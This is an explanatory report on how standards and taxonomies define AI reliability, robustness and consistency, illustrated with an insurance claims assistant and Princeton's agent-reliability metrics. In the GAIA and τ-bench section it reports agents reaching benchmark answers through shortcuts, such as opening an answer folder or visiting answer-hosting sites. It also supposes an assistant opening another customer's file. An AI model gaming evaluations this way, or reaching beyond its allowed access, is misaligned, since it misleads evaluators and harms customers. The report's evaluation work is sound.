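| Eticas taxonomy | Sub-item | Sub-item | Sub-item | Sub-item | Absent | Absent | Heading | Heading |

Security is in every list except the one by Pan and colleagues, while predictability is in only three of the nine. Its absence from the other six matters to the insurer, whose handlers see a confidence figure with every proposal and need to know whether to believe it. Pan and colleagues deliberately leave out accuracy because they regard average accuracy as a measure of what a system can do, not how dependably it does it.

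### Is reliability part of robustness?

The EU guidelines treat reliability as part of robustness, and the Fraunhofer catalogue does the reverse. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "robustness", which the guidelines use in a broad sense and the catalogue in a narrow one.

The expert group uses "robust" broadly. It is one of the group's three basic demands on AI, alongside "lawful" and "ethical", so it has to cover almost everything technical. Poretschkin and colleagues use the word much more narrowly, to mean that outputs stay consistent when inputs change slightly. Robustness in their sense could be one part of reliability, which could itself be one part of robustness in the expert group's sense.

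The difference affects what a reader can conclude from an audit report. Suppose the claims assistant passes a Fraunhofer-style robustness test, in which the auditor blurs customers' photographs and finds that the assistant's proposals hardly change. The proposals could still be wrong for both the blurred and the sharp photographs. Passing all four parts of the EU requirement would also give the reader some evidence about the assistant's accuracy, its resistance to attacks and what happens when it breaks down.

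Even with the two senses separated, the lists overlap only partly. The EU requirement includes safety and security, which Fraunhofer mostly moves to a separate dimension. But Fraunhofer keeps one kind of attack under reliability, adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. A Fraunhofer reliability assessment would therefore cover photographs altered in this way but leave the fail-safe functions of the surrounding software to the safety assessment.

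NIST makes "valid and reliable" the base, so a claims assistant that usually gets the amount wrong can't be trustworthy, even if it is private, transparent and secure. Poretschkin and colleagues reach a similar position. Before an assessment starts, they rate how much protection each dimension needs. A dimension with a low rating needs no further work, but they don't allow a low rating for reliability. They argue that if mistakes did no harm worth mentioning, random outputs would do just as well and nobody would need to assess the system. They add that a system needs some minimum level of function before it makes sense to assess the other dimensions.

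This is a good argument for testing reliability early, but it doesn't show that every other property depends on reliability. For example, an assistant that refers every claim to a human handler would be useless, but it would never refuse a valid claim by mistake.

Article 15 doesn't list reliability separately, but its other terms cover parts of the standard definition. Accuracy and robustness cover much of "perform as required" and "under given conditions", and the duty to perform consistently throughout the lifecycle specifies the time period. The article doesn't require a definition of failure or a unit of exposure, so a vendor could report 95 per cent accuracy for every version of the claims assistant without calculating how many failures the insurer should expect per 1,000 claims. As Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out, the Act also requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness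 without giving a method for assessing them.

### Rival definitions of reliability

ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary of AI terms, defines reliability as a "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", and the TAID Working Group adopts this wording. The familiar definition in TS 5723 instead requires the absence of failure over a given period. ISO and IEC published both documents in 2022.

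A system can meet either definition and fail the other. Suppose the claims assistant gets 9,990 of 10,000 insurance claims right. Most people would call that consistent intended behaviour, so the assistant meets ISO/IEC 22989. But if the given period is 10,000 claims, it fails TS 5723, which allows no failures in that period. Engineers usually avoid such a harsh result by allowing a certain failure rate, as the vendor did with its threshold of 1 claim per 100.

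Suppose the assistant proposes €1,170 for a damaged floor on Monday and €1,230 for the identical file on Tuesday. The handlers' figure is €1,200, so both proposals fall within the €50 margin that the vendor's claim allows. If all its proposals over the period vary like this but stay within the margin, the assistant meets TS 5723. But it fails a plain reading of ISO/IEC 22989 because its results aren't consistent, and two neighbours with the same damage could reasonably complain about the difference.

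The definitions also differ in what they compare behaviour with. If the developers meant the assistant to refuse claims filed more than 30 days after the damage, but the policy allows 60, the assistant behaves exactly as intended and still wrongly refuses many late claims. The defence annex partly addresses this problem with a longer definition, in which a reliable system provides "required" predictions and decisions "consistently correctly during its operation stage". Neither version includes the operating conditions or a specific number of uses.

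TS 5723 is the better starting point for an audit because its definition identifies what the auditor has to specify. Its weakness is that a system can count as reliable even if its outputs vary, as long as the requirement allows the variation. An insurer that wants identical files to get identical payments has to write that into the requirement.

Other definitions draw the boundary elsewhere. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, defines reliability as performing consistently well, as expected, in normal circumstances. It assigns unusual inputs to robustness and recovery from failures to resilience. This division is hard to apply when it is unclear which inputs are normal. Customers often send blurred photographs, for example, so an auditor could test them as ordinary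 claims or as disturbances. Poretschkin and colleagues accept that inputs with the usual corruptions belong to the system's regular work, but allow the assessor to examine them separately under robustness.

Poretschkin and colleagues use reliability as an umbrella term for the quality of the "AI component", meaning the model and its immediate processing. TS 5723 applies to any "item", which can be a whole system. If the claims assistant's model reads an estimate correctly but the database returns last year's policy, the system has failed even though the component worked correctly.

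The Eticas definition covers incorrect, inconsistent or "unreliable" outputs, and poor performance under expected conditions and perturbations. The word "unreliable" makes the definition partly circular, so an auditor could drop it without changing what the definition covers.

### Synonyms, containment, shared measures and conflicts

Some overlaps are only a matter of naming. NIST treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as two words for one characteristic, whereas Levene and colleagues define them separately and use "generalisability" to mean accurate decisions on new data. Poretschkin and colleagues use "robustness" for roughly what the defence annex calls the stability of a model. An auditor can deal with synonyms by writing the definition next to the word.

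A shared word with two meanings is more dangerous, because the reader sees no reason to check. Pan and colleagues use "consistency" to describe repeated runs of the same task. The defence annex uses it to mean that data should contain no contradictions, and its suggested checks include whether all dates follow one format. The vendor could report excellent consistency in the annex's sense while its assistant gave a different answer to the same claim every day.

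Containment occurs when a list makes one attribute part of another. NIST, for example, treats resilience as part of security, which also covers ways to prevent attacks and respond to them. A good overall result can then hide a poor result for one part. Under the Fraunhofer procedure, the assessor judges each risk area separately and records any shortfall, but a shortfall doesn't automatically fail the whole dimension. A reader who sees only that the claims assistant passed on reliability may never learn that its uncertainty estimates were poor. The audit report should therefore give the result for each part.

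Two attributes can also share a measure without meaning the same thing. The defence annex measures resilience by mean time to recovery, and uses the same figure with mean time to failure to calculate availability. Suppose one version of the claims assistant runs for an average of 99 hours before it fails and takes an average of 1 hour to recover, while another runs for 990 hours and takes 10. Both are available 99 per cent of the time, so the insurer can't distinguish them by availability alone, even though the first recovers ten times faster and the second fails about a tenth as often.

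Shared measures also make it easy to count the same evidence twice. The annex suggests measuring accuracy both for the entry "accuracy" and for "model correctness", the ability to maintain performance under all normal conditions. If the vendor runs one test on 1,000 claims and reports the result under both names, the report will look fuller without giving the insurer any more information.

Two lists really conflict when they lead to different verdicts on the same facts, and relabelling can't resolve this. Suppose an auditor tests the assistant on 900 ordinary claims and 100 with doctored photographs, and finds 5 failures among the ordinary claims and 40 among the doctored ones. Eticas assigns deliberate attacks to Security and Misuse and keeps unintentional failures in Reliability, so its reliability result would be 5 failures in 900, or about 0.6 per 100, which is within the vendor's threshold.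 The Fraunhofer catalogue would also count the 40 failures in 100 against reliability. Eticas justifies its boundary by arguing that planning for attackers and controlling quality are different disciplines. That is a sensible way to divide an audit team, but the insurer loses money on a doctored photograph whichever discipline is responsible.

The lists also conflict on accuracy. Fraunhofer includes it among the usual measures of reliability on regular inputs, whereas Pan and colleagues exclude average accuracy from reliability. Their list still includes one measure that depends partly on correctness, which is how often all of several repeated attempts at a task succeed. An assistant that gave the same wrong answer every time would score poorly on that measure despite being consistent.

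These conflicts between definitions differ from trade-offs between properties, in which improving one property makes another worse. NIST warns of a tension between accuracy and robustness, and Poretschkin and colleagues note that a more transparent system can give attackers useful information. Better wording would not remove a trade-off, so someone has to decide how much of one property to give up for the other.

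### The defence annex as a worked case

The annex's entry on reliability shows how several of these overlaps can meet in one place. The TAID Working Group recommends evaluating a system on five things:

- performance on data similar to the training data
- performance on data with some variation
- the ability to recognise data that is very different
- the quality of its confidence estimates, known as calibration
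- robustness to adversarially altered inputs.

For the claims assistant, an auditor might begin with repair estimates on the usual forms, then try estimates on a builder's own template. Next, the auditor could submit a claim for a damaged car, which the assistant should recognise as outside its job. To check calibration, the auditor would see whether about 90 per cent of the proposals with a stated confidence of about 90 per cent were right. Finally, the auditor would submit doctored photographs.

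The five tests would not, however, establish reliability as the annex defines it, by consistent behaviour, because none of them involves running the same claim twice. That test is under "repeatability", where the suggested metric is the standard deviation of the results. The five tests also don't produce a failure rate over a period. The auditor has to turn to "dependability" for that, which the annex defines as the "ability to perform as and when required" and measures by failure rates and numbers of faults. This entry is much closer in substance to the TS 5723 definition of reliability than the annex's "reliability" entry is.

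The working group took the five tests from *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, an article by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre. As the title suggests, a system may score better on reliability metrics without becoming more reliable, which is a reason for caution about using the tests as a definition.

Robustness also has its own entry, with suggested metrics that include measuring errors and delays, introducing errors on purpose and simulating attacks. An auditor who followed both entries would test resistance to attacks twice, or would have to decide which entry each result belonged under. By contrast, predictability, which the annex defines as allowing people to make "reliable assumptions" about the output, has no metric, even though calibration, an obvious candidate, appears under reliability.

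Fifteen of the 47 entries have "None" as their metric, including predictability, quality, usability, observability and autonomy. The five entries in the "safety properties" group cover self-protection, autonomy, levels of autonomy for weapons, certification and sovereignty. None of the five has a metric or defines safety.

Some of the remaining metrics don't measure anything. Under traceability, the annex lists activities such as keeping logs and providing documentation. Under interpretability, it names methods for producing explanations but gives no way to judge whether the explanations are good. The metric for responsibility is a reference to transparency. "None" would have been more useful in these cases, because an auditor would then know that someone still has to devise a test.

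### What mappings between lists keep and lose

Many organisations try to deal with the variety by mapping one list onto another, which can save a lot of work. Galdon Clavell and colleagues trace one risk, the leaking of personal data, from seven external frameworks to a single test. Using published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, they report that the model disclosed email addresses from its context in 0 per cent of trials when the prompt contained no examples of disclosure, 51 per cent with one example, and 84 per cent with three. A company that had to address the risk under all seven frameworks could use the same figures for each.

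The mapping doesn't show whether 51 per cent is acceptable under any of the seven frameworks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the result on their own scale, which isn't part of the frameworks. They have run the full process, from test to grade, only for risks in privacy and in bias and fairness. For reliability, Eticas has so far only shown where its concepts correspond to those in other lists.

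Their comparison with 18 frameworks improves on a plain tick by recording how close each match is: exact, close, broader, narrower or merely related. In the summary table, however, a category gets the top mark for a framework if even one of its subcategories has a close or exact match there. Reliability gets this mark for the AI Act, the NIST framework and the OECD principles. This doesn't mean that the three cover the same ground, because two lists can each have a close match with a third and still have little in common with each other. The OECD principle includes security and safety, which NIST puts under other headings, and Article 15 of the AI Act has no reliability heading.

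Levene and colleagues left out more when they reduced four frameworks to five shared headings: governance and accountability, transparency and explainability, fairness and bias mitigation, human rights and societal impact, and data privacy and security. Reliability, robustness and safety are missing, although the EU, NIST and OECD lists each have a heading for at least one of them. Someone who planned an audit from these five headings would not find out whether the system works. Levene and colleagues offer the summary only as a small-scale comparison and warn that similar terms may differ significantly in meaning. They suggest using the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989 instead, which would reduce the confusion but not end it, because TS 5723 defines reliability differently.

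A mapping can also keep an attribute's name when its original measure no longer works. Kuwajima and Ishikawa checked whether SQuaRE's measures still work for machine learning. Functional completeness, for example, compares the number of missing functions with the number specified. These are easy to count in an accounting program with a written list of functions. But a pedestrian detector has one large function, learned from data, which it performs well in some conditions and badly in others. Kuwajima and Ishikawa propose dividing the test data by type of pedestrian and by weather and evaluating each part separately, which means experts in the field have to decide what to count.

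They also tried to match every part of the EU guidelines to SQuaRE, and concluded that most of the guidelines had no place in it. They split the item "reliability and reproducibility", matching reliability to the SQuaRE characteristic of the same name but discussing reproducibility under accountability. Fraunhofer puts reproducibility under transparency. Reproducibility therefore falls under robustness, accountability or transparency, depending on the list, and an auditor who looks under only one of these headings could easily miss it.

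A mapping from an audit criterion to several lists is therefore most useful when it gives the criterion's definition and measure as well as its name. If the insurer's auditor writes "repeatability: the difference between proposals when the same file goes through the assistant ten times", readers who prefer any of the lists can find the result and see what it covers. Another safeguard is to start from the external list, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues did. They looked for each of NIST's twelve generative AI risks in their own taxonomy, which covered seven directly and four partly but omitted intellectual property. They report the gap because they consider an honest gap more useful than a weak match. A table that starts from one's own categories would not show the gap, because it would have no row for the missing category.

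### What an auditor can test

An auditor can test some items on the lists by running the system. These include accuracy on a defined set of cases, agreement between repeated runs, performance on a stated range of altered inputs, calibration, recovery time and the rate of forbidden actions. The lists usually leave out the number of cases and the pass mark, so the auditor has to find them in the audit criteria.

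Other items, including accountability, certification and stakeholder participation, describe the people around the system, so an auditor cannot settle them with test claims. The defence annex defines accountability as being answerable for actions, decisions and performance. To check it, an auditor would look at contracts and job descriptions, and perhaps ask who dealt with the last complaint. NIST notes that accountability and transparency also relate to processes inside an organisation.

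The Fraunhofer catalogue marks each measure with the evidence it needs: documentation, a test report or a process description. Many need more than one. An assessment can take place before anyone uses the system, so the assessor may have to judge a plan for changes over time. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore ask that an assessment during operation also check whether the planned processes exist and work. An insurer that reads only the earlier report would know that the vendor intends to monitor the assistant each month, but not whether the vendor does so.

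Several items are partly about the system and partly about the organisation that uses it. Under the OECD principle, for example, there should be mechanisms to override a system that causes undue harm. The auditor can press the stop button and measure how long the claims assistant takes to stop. But the override also depends on the insurer, because someone there must notice the harm in time and have the authority to press the button.

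An auditor can't test some items as written. "Function appropriately" and "unreasonable" risk in the OECD principle have no fixed meaning, and neither does an "appropriate level" of accuracy in Article 15. The annex's definition of resilience requires a system to recover "quickly" after an incident. Such words suit a principle or a law that must cover everything from spam filters to surgical robots, but an auditor needs a specific threshold, such as recovery within ten minutes.

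The annex's definition of robustness needs more than an added figure, because it requires a system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". No finite test could confirm that a system meets this requirement, and the insurer's system would fail it if the data centre flooded. The auditor has to replace "any" with a list of circumstances, such as blurred photographs, missing pages and a slow database, and the insurer should check that list before the test begins.

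## Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is how close a system's results are to the true or accepted ones. When the results are amounts of money, an auditor can measure accuracy as the average distance from the correct figure. In most tests of AI, accuracy is the share of tasks the system gets right.

When a task has several steps, the auditor has to decide what counts as a correct response. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, describes a strict rule for tool use. A response is correct only if the agent called the right tools with the right parameters, or called none when it needed none. Two related measures help show what went wrong. Recall is the share of the necessary calls that the agent made correctly, and precision is the share of its calls that were correct. Suppose the assistant correctly makes the two calls it needs, querying the policy database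 and reading the repair estimate, but also opens another customer's file. Its recall is 100 per cent and its precision is 67 per cent, but the response is wrong under the strict rule.

Accuracy alone doesn't establish reliability because it averages over tasks and runs. It hides which tasks go wrong, as it did for the customers who speak English as a second language. It also doesn't show whether the assistant would decide the same claim correctly again tomorrow. Measuring that requires running each task more than once.

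### When a test supports a claim about real use

A test set is the collection of tasks used to measure accuracy. The result applies to real use only if the test tasks resemble the real ones and occur in similar proportions. Suppose the assistant decides 98 per cent of simple claims correctly and 80 per cent of complicated ones. On a test set with nine simple claims for every complicated one, its accuracy is 96.2 per cent. A branch that receives equal numbers of each should expect 89 per cent. The auditor can test a random sample of the branch's own recent claims, or measure accuracy on each type separately and weight the results by the branch's mix.

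The agent also has to solve the test tasks by means available in real use. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website of test results, describes three shortcuts that its researchers found and closed in their tests on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The correct answers were in a folder that the agent could open, some file paths contained the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. Princeton's separate *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard dropped one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test. A new insurance claim has no answer online, so accuracy that depends on such shortcuts would disappear in real use.

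Test software can also make an agent look worse than it is. In the GAIA tests, the agent failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because the software around it lacked a component. For the insurer, these count as failures of the vendor's product only if the product has the same defect.

### Wrong answer keys

Even a representative test set gives the wrong accuracy if its answers are wrong. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a widely used benchmark, an agent handles customer-service requests while a second language model plays the customer. The agent passes if the final database matches a target state. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon checked the 50 tasks about airline bookings and found errors in 24. Princeton's notes on the original benchmark list incorrect answer keys, contradictions in the airline's policy and ambiguous task descriptions.

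On the other 26 tasks, which Princeton calls the clean subset, agents do much better. In Princeton's results, o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, had an accuracy of 49.6 per cent on all 50 tasks and 72.3 per cent on the clean 26. If both figures come from the same runs, o1 passed only about 25 per cent of its attempts at the 24 flawed tasks. The flawed tasks may also have been harder, so the flaws may not account for the whole difference.

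Grading errors affect some measures more than others. An agent that solves a task correctly every time and is marked wrong every time is still consistent. But it looks badly overconfident, because it reports high confidence in those answers. The o1 results fit this pattern. Its consistency score rises only from 0.69 to 0.73 on the clean tasks, while its predictability score rises from 0.64 to 0.75.

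Even a better answer key than τ-bench's can spoil an audit. If the handlers who supply the answer key for the claims assistant are wrong on 1 claim in 100, a perfect assistant will appear to fail about that often and could easily miss the vendor's threshold of 1 failure per 100 claims. The key's error rate must be well below the failure rate the auditor wants to detect.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a procedure for finding such errors and applies it to the same airline tasks. A reviewer takes a run marked as a failure and checks whether the agent clearly broke a written rule, then whether it reasonably followed the customer's instructions. If the agent did nothing wrong, the task may be faulty. But the procedure skips every run marked as a success, so it can't find wrong answers that the answer key accepts. Correcting only the wrongly failed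 runs raises the measured accuracy, so an auditor should also check a random sample of the passes.

Checking every task by hand is slow but worthwhile. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark in the same style, replayed the reference solutions automatically and reviewed all 580 tasks manually. The manual review found 101 tasks that needed correction before release. A person also completed selected tasks that the tested models had failed in every trial, to show that these tasks were possible.

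### The Princeton study of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The Princeton group released the study in February 2026 and published an expanded version at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The expanded version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran as an agent on GAIA's 165 validation tasks and the clean airline tasks from τ-bench.

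The protocol calls for running every task five times. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls random variation in its output, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences when a server processes many requests together. An agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy, so the researchers warn that their tests could overestimate its reliability at that setting.

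They also repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats, asked the agents how confident they were, and had a language model look for broken rules. They calculated twelve metrics from all the results.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in repeated runs; similar mix of actions; similar order of actions; similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy retained with faulty tools; with altered data formats; with reworded instructions |
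| Predictability | Match between confidence and success rate; higher confidence in successes than in failures; a combined score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule; severity of the violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is left out because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures. A score of 0.87 doesn't mean the agent completes 87 tasks in 100 without failure. Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics a "working operationalization" because, for general-purpose agents, nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure or which mix of tasks to expect. For the claims assistant, the vendor and the insurer can settle both, so their auditor can estimate an actual failure rate.

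The main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On the tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent among the 15 agents, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

Some of this contrast comes from how the researchers built the score. No agent's robustness score is below 0.84, even among agents that solve few tasks, which leaves the average little room to rise. Predictability varies much more, from 0.43 to 0.84. The six most accurate agents also have the six highest overall reliability scores, so accuracy and reliability are clearly related. The finding is more convincing for consistency, which ranges only from 0.69 to 0.84 and doesn't follow accuracy closely. The study used a single agent program for each benchmark, and another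 might give a model a different profile. The tracker has no results for models released after May 2026.

### Outcome consistency, pass@k and pass^k

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent keeps succeeding or keeps failing when it repeats a task. Let p be the share of runs in which it succeeds at a given task. The consistency for that task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the mean over all T tasks:

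C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score is 1 minus the variance of the pass-or-fail result divided by its maximum possible value. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.25, when p is one half. The score is therefore 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

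Two other measures also use repeated runs, and their names are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* credits τ-bench with introducing pass^k. If the runs are independent, a task with success rate p has

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

and the agent's score is again the mean over tasks. Pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise a good result and discard the others, such as a computer program that comes with tests. Pass^k suits work in which every failure has a cost. Pan and colleagues recommend this all-of-k reporting for reliability.

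Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 80 per cent on ten tasks. Agent A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Agent B solves each task 80 per cent of the time.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

If the tasks were types of insurance claim, an insurer could have people process the two types Agent A does badly on and leave the rest to the agent. It couldn't do this with Agent B, which fails some of the time on every type.

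Agent B has one advantage, which is that the insurer could improve its accuracy by running it several times on each claim and taking the majority answer. If the decision is yes or no and the runs are independent, the majority of five runs would be right about 94 per cent of the time. The same method would leave Agent A at 80 per cent. It is possible only if the agent proposes decisions without carrying them out, because five runs of an agent that pays customers directly could produce five payments.

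### Why a few runs overstate consistency

With only five runs per task, Agent B will usually look more consistent than it is. It succeeds five times in a row on about a third of tasks, and each of these then scores a perfect 1. If C is the true consistency and K is the number of runs per task, the expected score is

C + (1 − C)/K

Agent B's expected score is 0.36 + 0.64/5, or about 0.49. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would have a true consistency of 0 but an expected score of 0.2. Agent A's expected score stays at 1, the maximum. A small number of runs therefore makes agents look more alike.

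An auditor can remove this bias by multiplying the observed score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing the result by K − 1. More runs also reduce the bias, and 50 runs per task would lower Agent B's expected score to about 0.37. The share of tasks that an agent solves in all five runs doesn't have this bias and would average 0.33 for Agent B.

The Princeton researchers chose not to correct for the bias because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed. Their earlier formula had a different problem. It divided one estimate of the variance by another that was smaller whenever the runs disagreed. This produced a negative number, which the software replaced with zero, so a task with four successes and one failure scored the same as one with an almost even split. Readers of the preprint noticed the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

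The old score was in effect the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. For example, GPT-5.2 (xhigh) scored 0.538 in Princeton's earlier results because all its runs agreed on 14 of the 26 clean tasks. The old scores aren't comparable with the corrected ones, so an audit report should print the formula and the number of runs beside any consistency figure.

The corrected scores for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on Princeton's clean airline tasks show how much the choice of measure matters. The paper specifies five runs per task, but these scores fit three. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5 per cent matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives that percentage. With three runs per task, each agent's accuracy and consistency scores can be used to calculate the approximate number of tasks it solved every time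 and the number it solved at least once.

| Agent and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Same outcome in all runs | Solved in all runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 19 of 26 | 1 to 3 | 8 to 10 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 20 of 26 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 21 of 26 | 18 or 19 | 23 or 24 |

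The agents hardly differ in outcome consistency, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 amounts to a single task. But GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks in all three runs, compared with 12 or 13 for GPT-5.2. For an airline that wanted requests handled correctly every time, that would be a large improvement in reliability. Correcting for the small number of runs lowers the consistency scores to about 0.64, 0.69 and 0.74, which widens the gaps slightly. With so few tasks and runs, however, chance could account for much of the difference in consistency.

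GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench, where its consistency score was 0.84. Princeton's page for the model lists a consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and an accuracy of 62.8 per cent. The consistency scores also cover the agent's actions and use of resources. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents behave more consistently on τ-bench because it offers a limited set of actions, whereas a GAIA question can lead to many different web searches. The insurer would therefore need to measure consistency on its own claims.

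### Consistency of actions and cost

An agent can reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues compare these routes in two ways. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, they use only successful runs. One metric compares how often the agent used each type of action. The other compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence.

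Suppose the claims assistant opens the file, checks the policy, reads the estimate and proposes a payment. In another run it reads the estimate before it checks the policy. Both runs contain the same actions, so the mix of actions scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements out of four actions, so the order scores 0.5. This difference is probably harmless, but order would matter if the assistant sometimes opened a customer's file before checking who was asking. When the sequence varies between runs, it is also harder for an auditor to predict from a few logs how the assistant will behave in the next run.

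Agents in the study were more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. On Princeton's GAIA leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for the mix and 0.53 for the order. Rabanser and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the agents' planning is unstable.

Resource consistency covers resources such as cost, running time and the number of calls to outside software. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They average these ratios to get r, and the score is exp(−r). If half the assistant's runs on a claim cost 5 cents and half cost 15, the ratio is 0.5 and the score for cost alone is about 0.61. An insurer might tolerate variable costs if the average was low, but unpredictable running times would be a problem if customers were waiting for an answer. Resource consistency scores were lower on GAIA than on τ-bench.

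### An agent that always fails

An agent that fails every task in every run has an outcome consistency of 1. On Princeton's GAIA leaderboard, the least accurate agent answers only 12.9 per cent of questions correctly, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 ties for the highest with that of an agent that answers 79.2 per cent correctly.

Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. If an agent's accuracy is a, written as a fraction, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², because the mean of the squares of a set of numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' mean. The minimum is 0 at 50 per cent accuracy but 0.55 at 12.9 per cent, so a very weak agent is guaranteed a fairly high score.

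This affects another of the study's findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Smaller models may also score well on consistency because they fail the same tasks every time. The researchers accept a similar explanation for the models that become more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. Comparing large and small models of equal accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

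An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent but as unreliable as possible, so outcome consistency is informative only alongside accuracy. Pass^k combines the two in one score and gives such an agent 0, but it can't show whether a low score comes from tasks the agent never solves or from tasks it solves only sometimes.

The measure also depends only on whether each attempt succeeds or fails. The tracker describes it as measuring whether an agent gives the same final response every time, but the formula can't detect a change between two wrong answers or two acceptable ones. If the assistant proposed €300, €700 and €2,000 for the same damaged floor, and the correct amount was €1,200, its outcome consistency would be a perfect 1. An auditor should therefore also measure the spread of the amounts.

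### Work that should vary

Consistency is the wrong goal for some work. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ten ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues reply to this objection that users can weight each dimension differently or leave it out. They add that a fixed order of actions isn't always desirable either, because exploring several routes can help an agent get past unexpected obstacles.

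The reply is reasonable, but it means that an overall reliability score has no fixed meaning across uses. The requirement has to state what should stay the same. For the brainstorming tool, it might state that every idea must fit the budget and none may repeat an earlier one. An auditor could then test whether the tool meets this requirement in every run while the ideas vary. Similarly, the claims assistant could word its letters differently each day as long as the payment and the policy clause stayed the same.

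### Would a capable enough agent need a separate test?

Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with 100 per cent accuracy is also perfectly consistent, just as a classifier that makes no mistakes can't make more of them for one group than for another. All this might be unnecessary if models became that accurate, but they argue that current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks. Below 100 per cent, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do.

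The range of possible outcome consistency scores narrows as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy, the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99 per cent, it can't be below 0.96, so it is no longer very informative.

Two assistants with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, and this can matter when they do the same work many times. Suppose an insurer is comparing two assistants that are both 99 per cent accurate. One always fails on 1 type of claim in 100 and never on the others, while the other has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any claim. If each type of claim comes in 100 times, the first assistant will handle 99 per cent of the types without failing, and the second only about 37 per cent. The insurer could send the type the first assistant fails on to a human handler, but with the second it would have to check every claim or accept the failures.

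Even 100 per cent accuracy on a benchmark would not show that an agent is reliable because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent can do well on a benchmark and still perform much worse when the input changes slightly.

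## Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the degree to which a system's performance holds when its inputs or surroundings vary. If the claims assistant still proposes the right payment when a customer sends a blurred photograph, that is evidence of robustness. Resilience is the ability to withstand a disturbance and return to normal function. An auditor would have evidence of it if the policy database crashed and the assistant worked normally again ten minutes later. Standards bodies define both words in several ways, and an auditor can't test some of the definitions as written.

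### Rival definitions of robustness

NIST, following TS 5723, defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The TAID Working Group relies on ISO/IEC 22989, which instead says "under any circumstances". arc42, a website on software quality, quotes the same phrase from ISO/IEC 25059.

No test can cover every circumstance, so an auditor has to replace "any" with a specified range of conditions, such as photographs with up to a stated amount of blur. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), on statistical tests of neural networks, keeps "under any circumstances" in its definition but requires an organisation to document the system's intended domain and the unusual conditions under test. An auditor also has to specify the range meant by "a variety of circumstances", because two slightly different levels of blur would count as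 a variety.

The draft also separates unusual conditions inside the intended domain from conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. For the claims assistant, a blurred photograph of water damage is inside and a claim for storm damage is outside. Poor results on storm damage wouldn't contradict the vendor's claim, but they would be a useful warning to an insurer whose customers sometimes fill in the wrong form.

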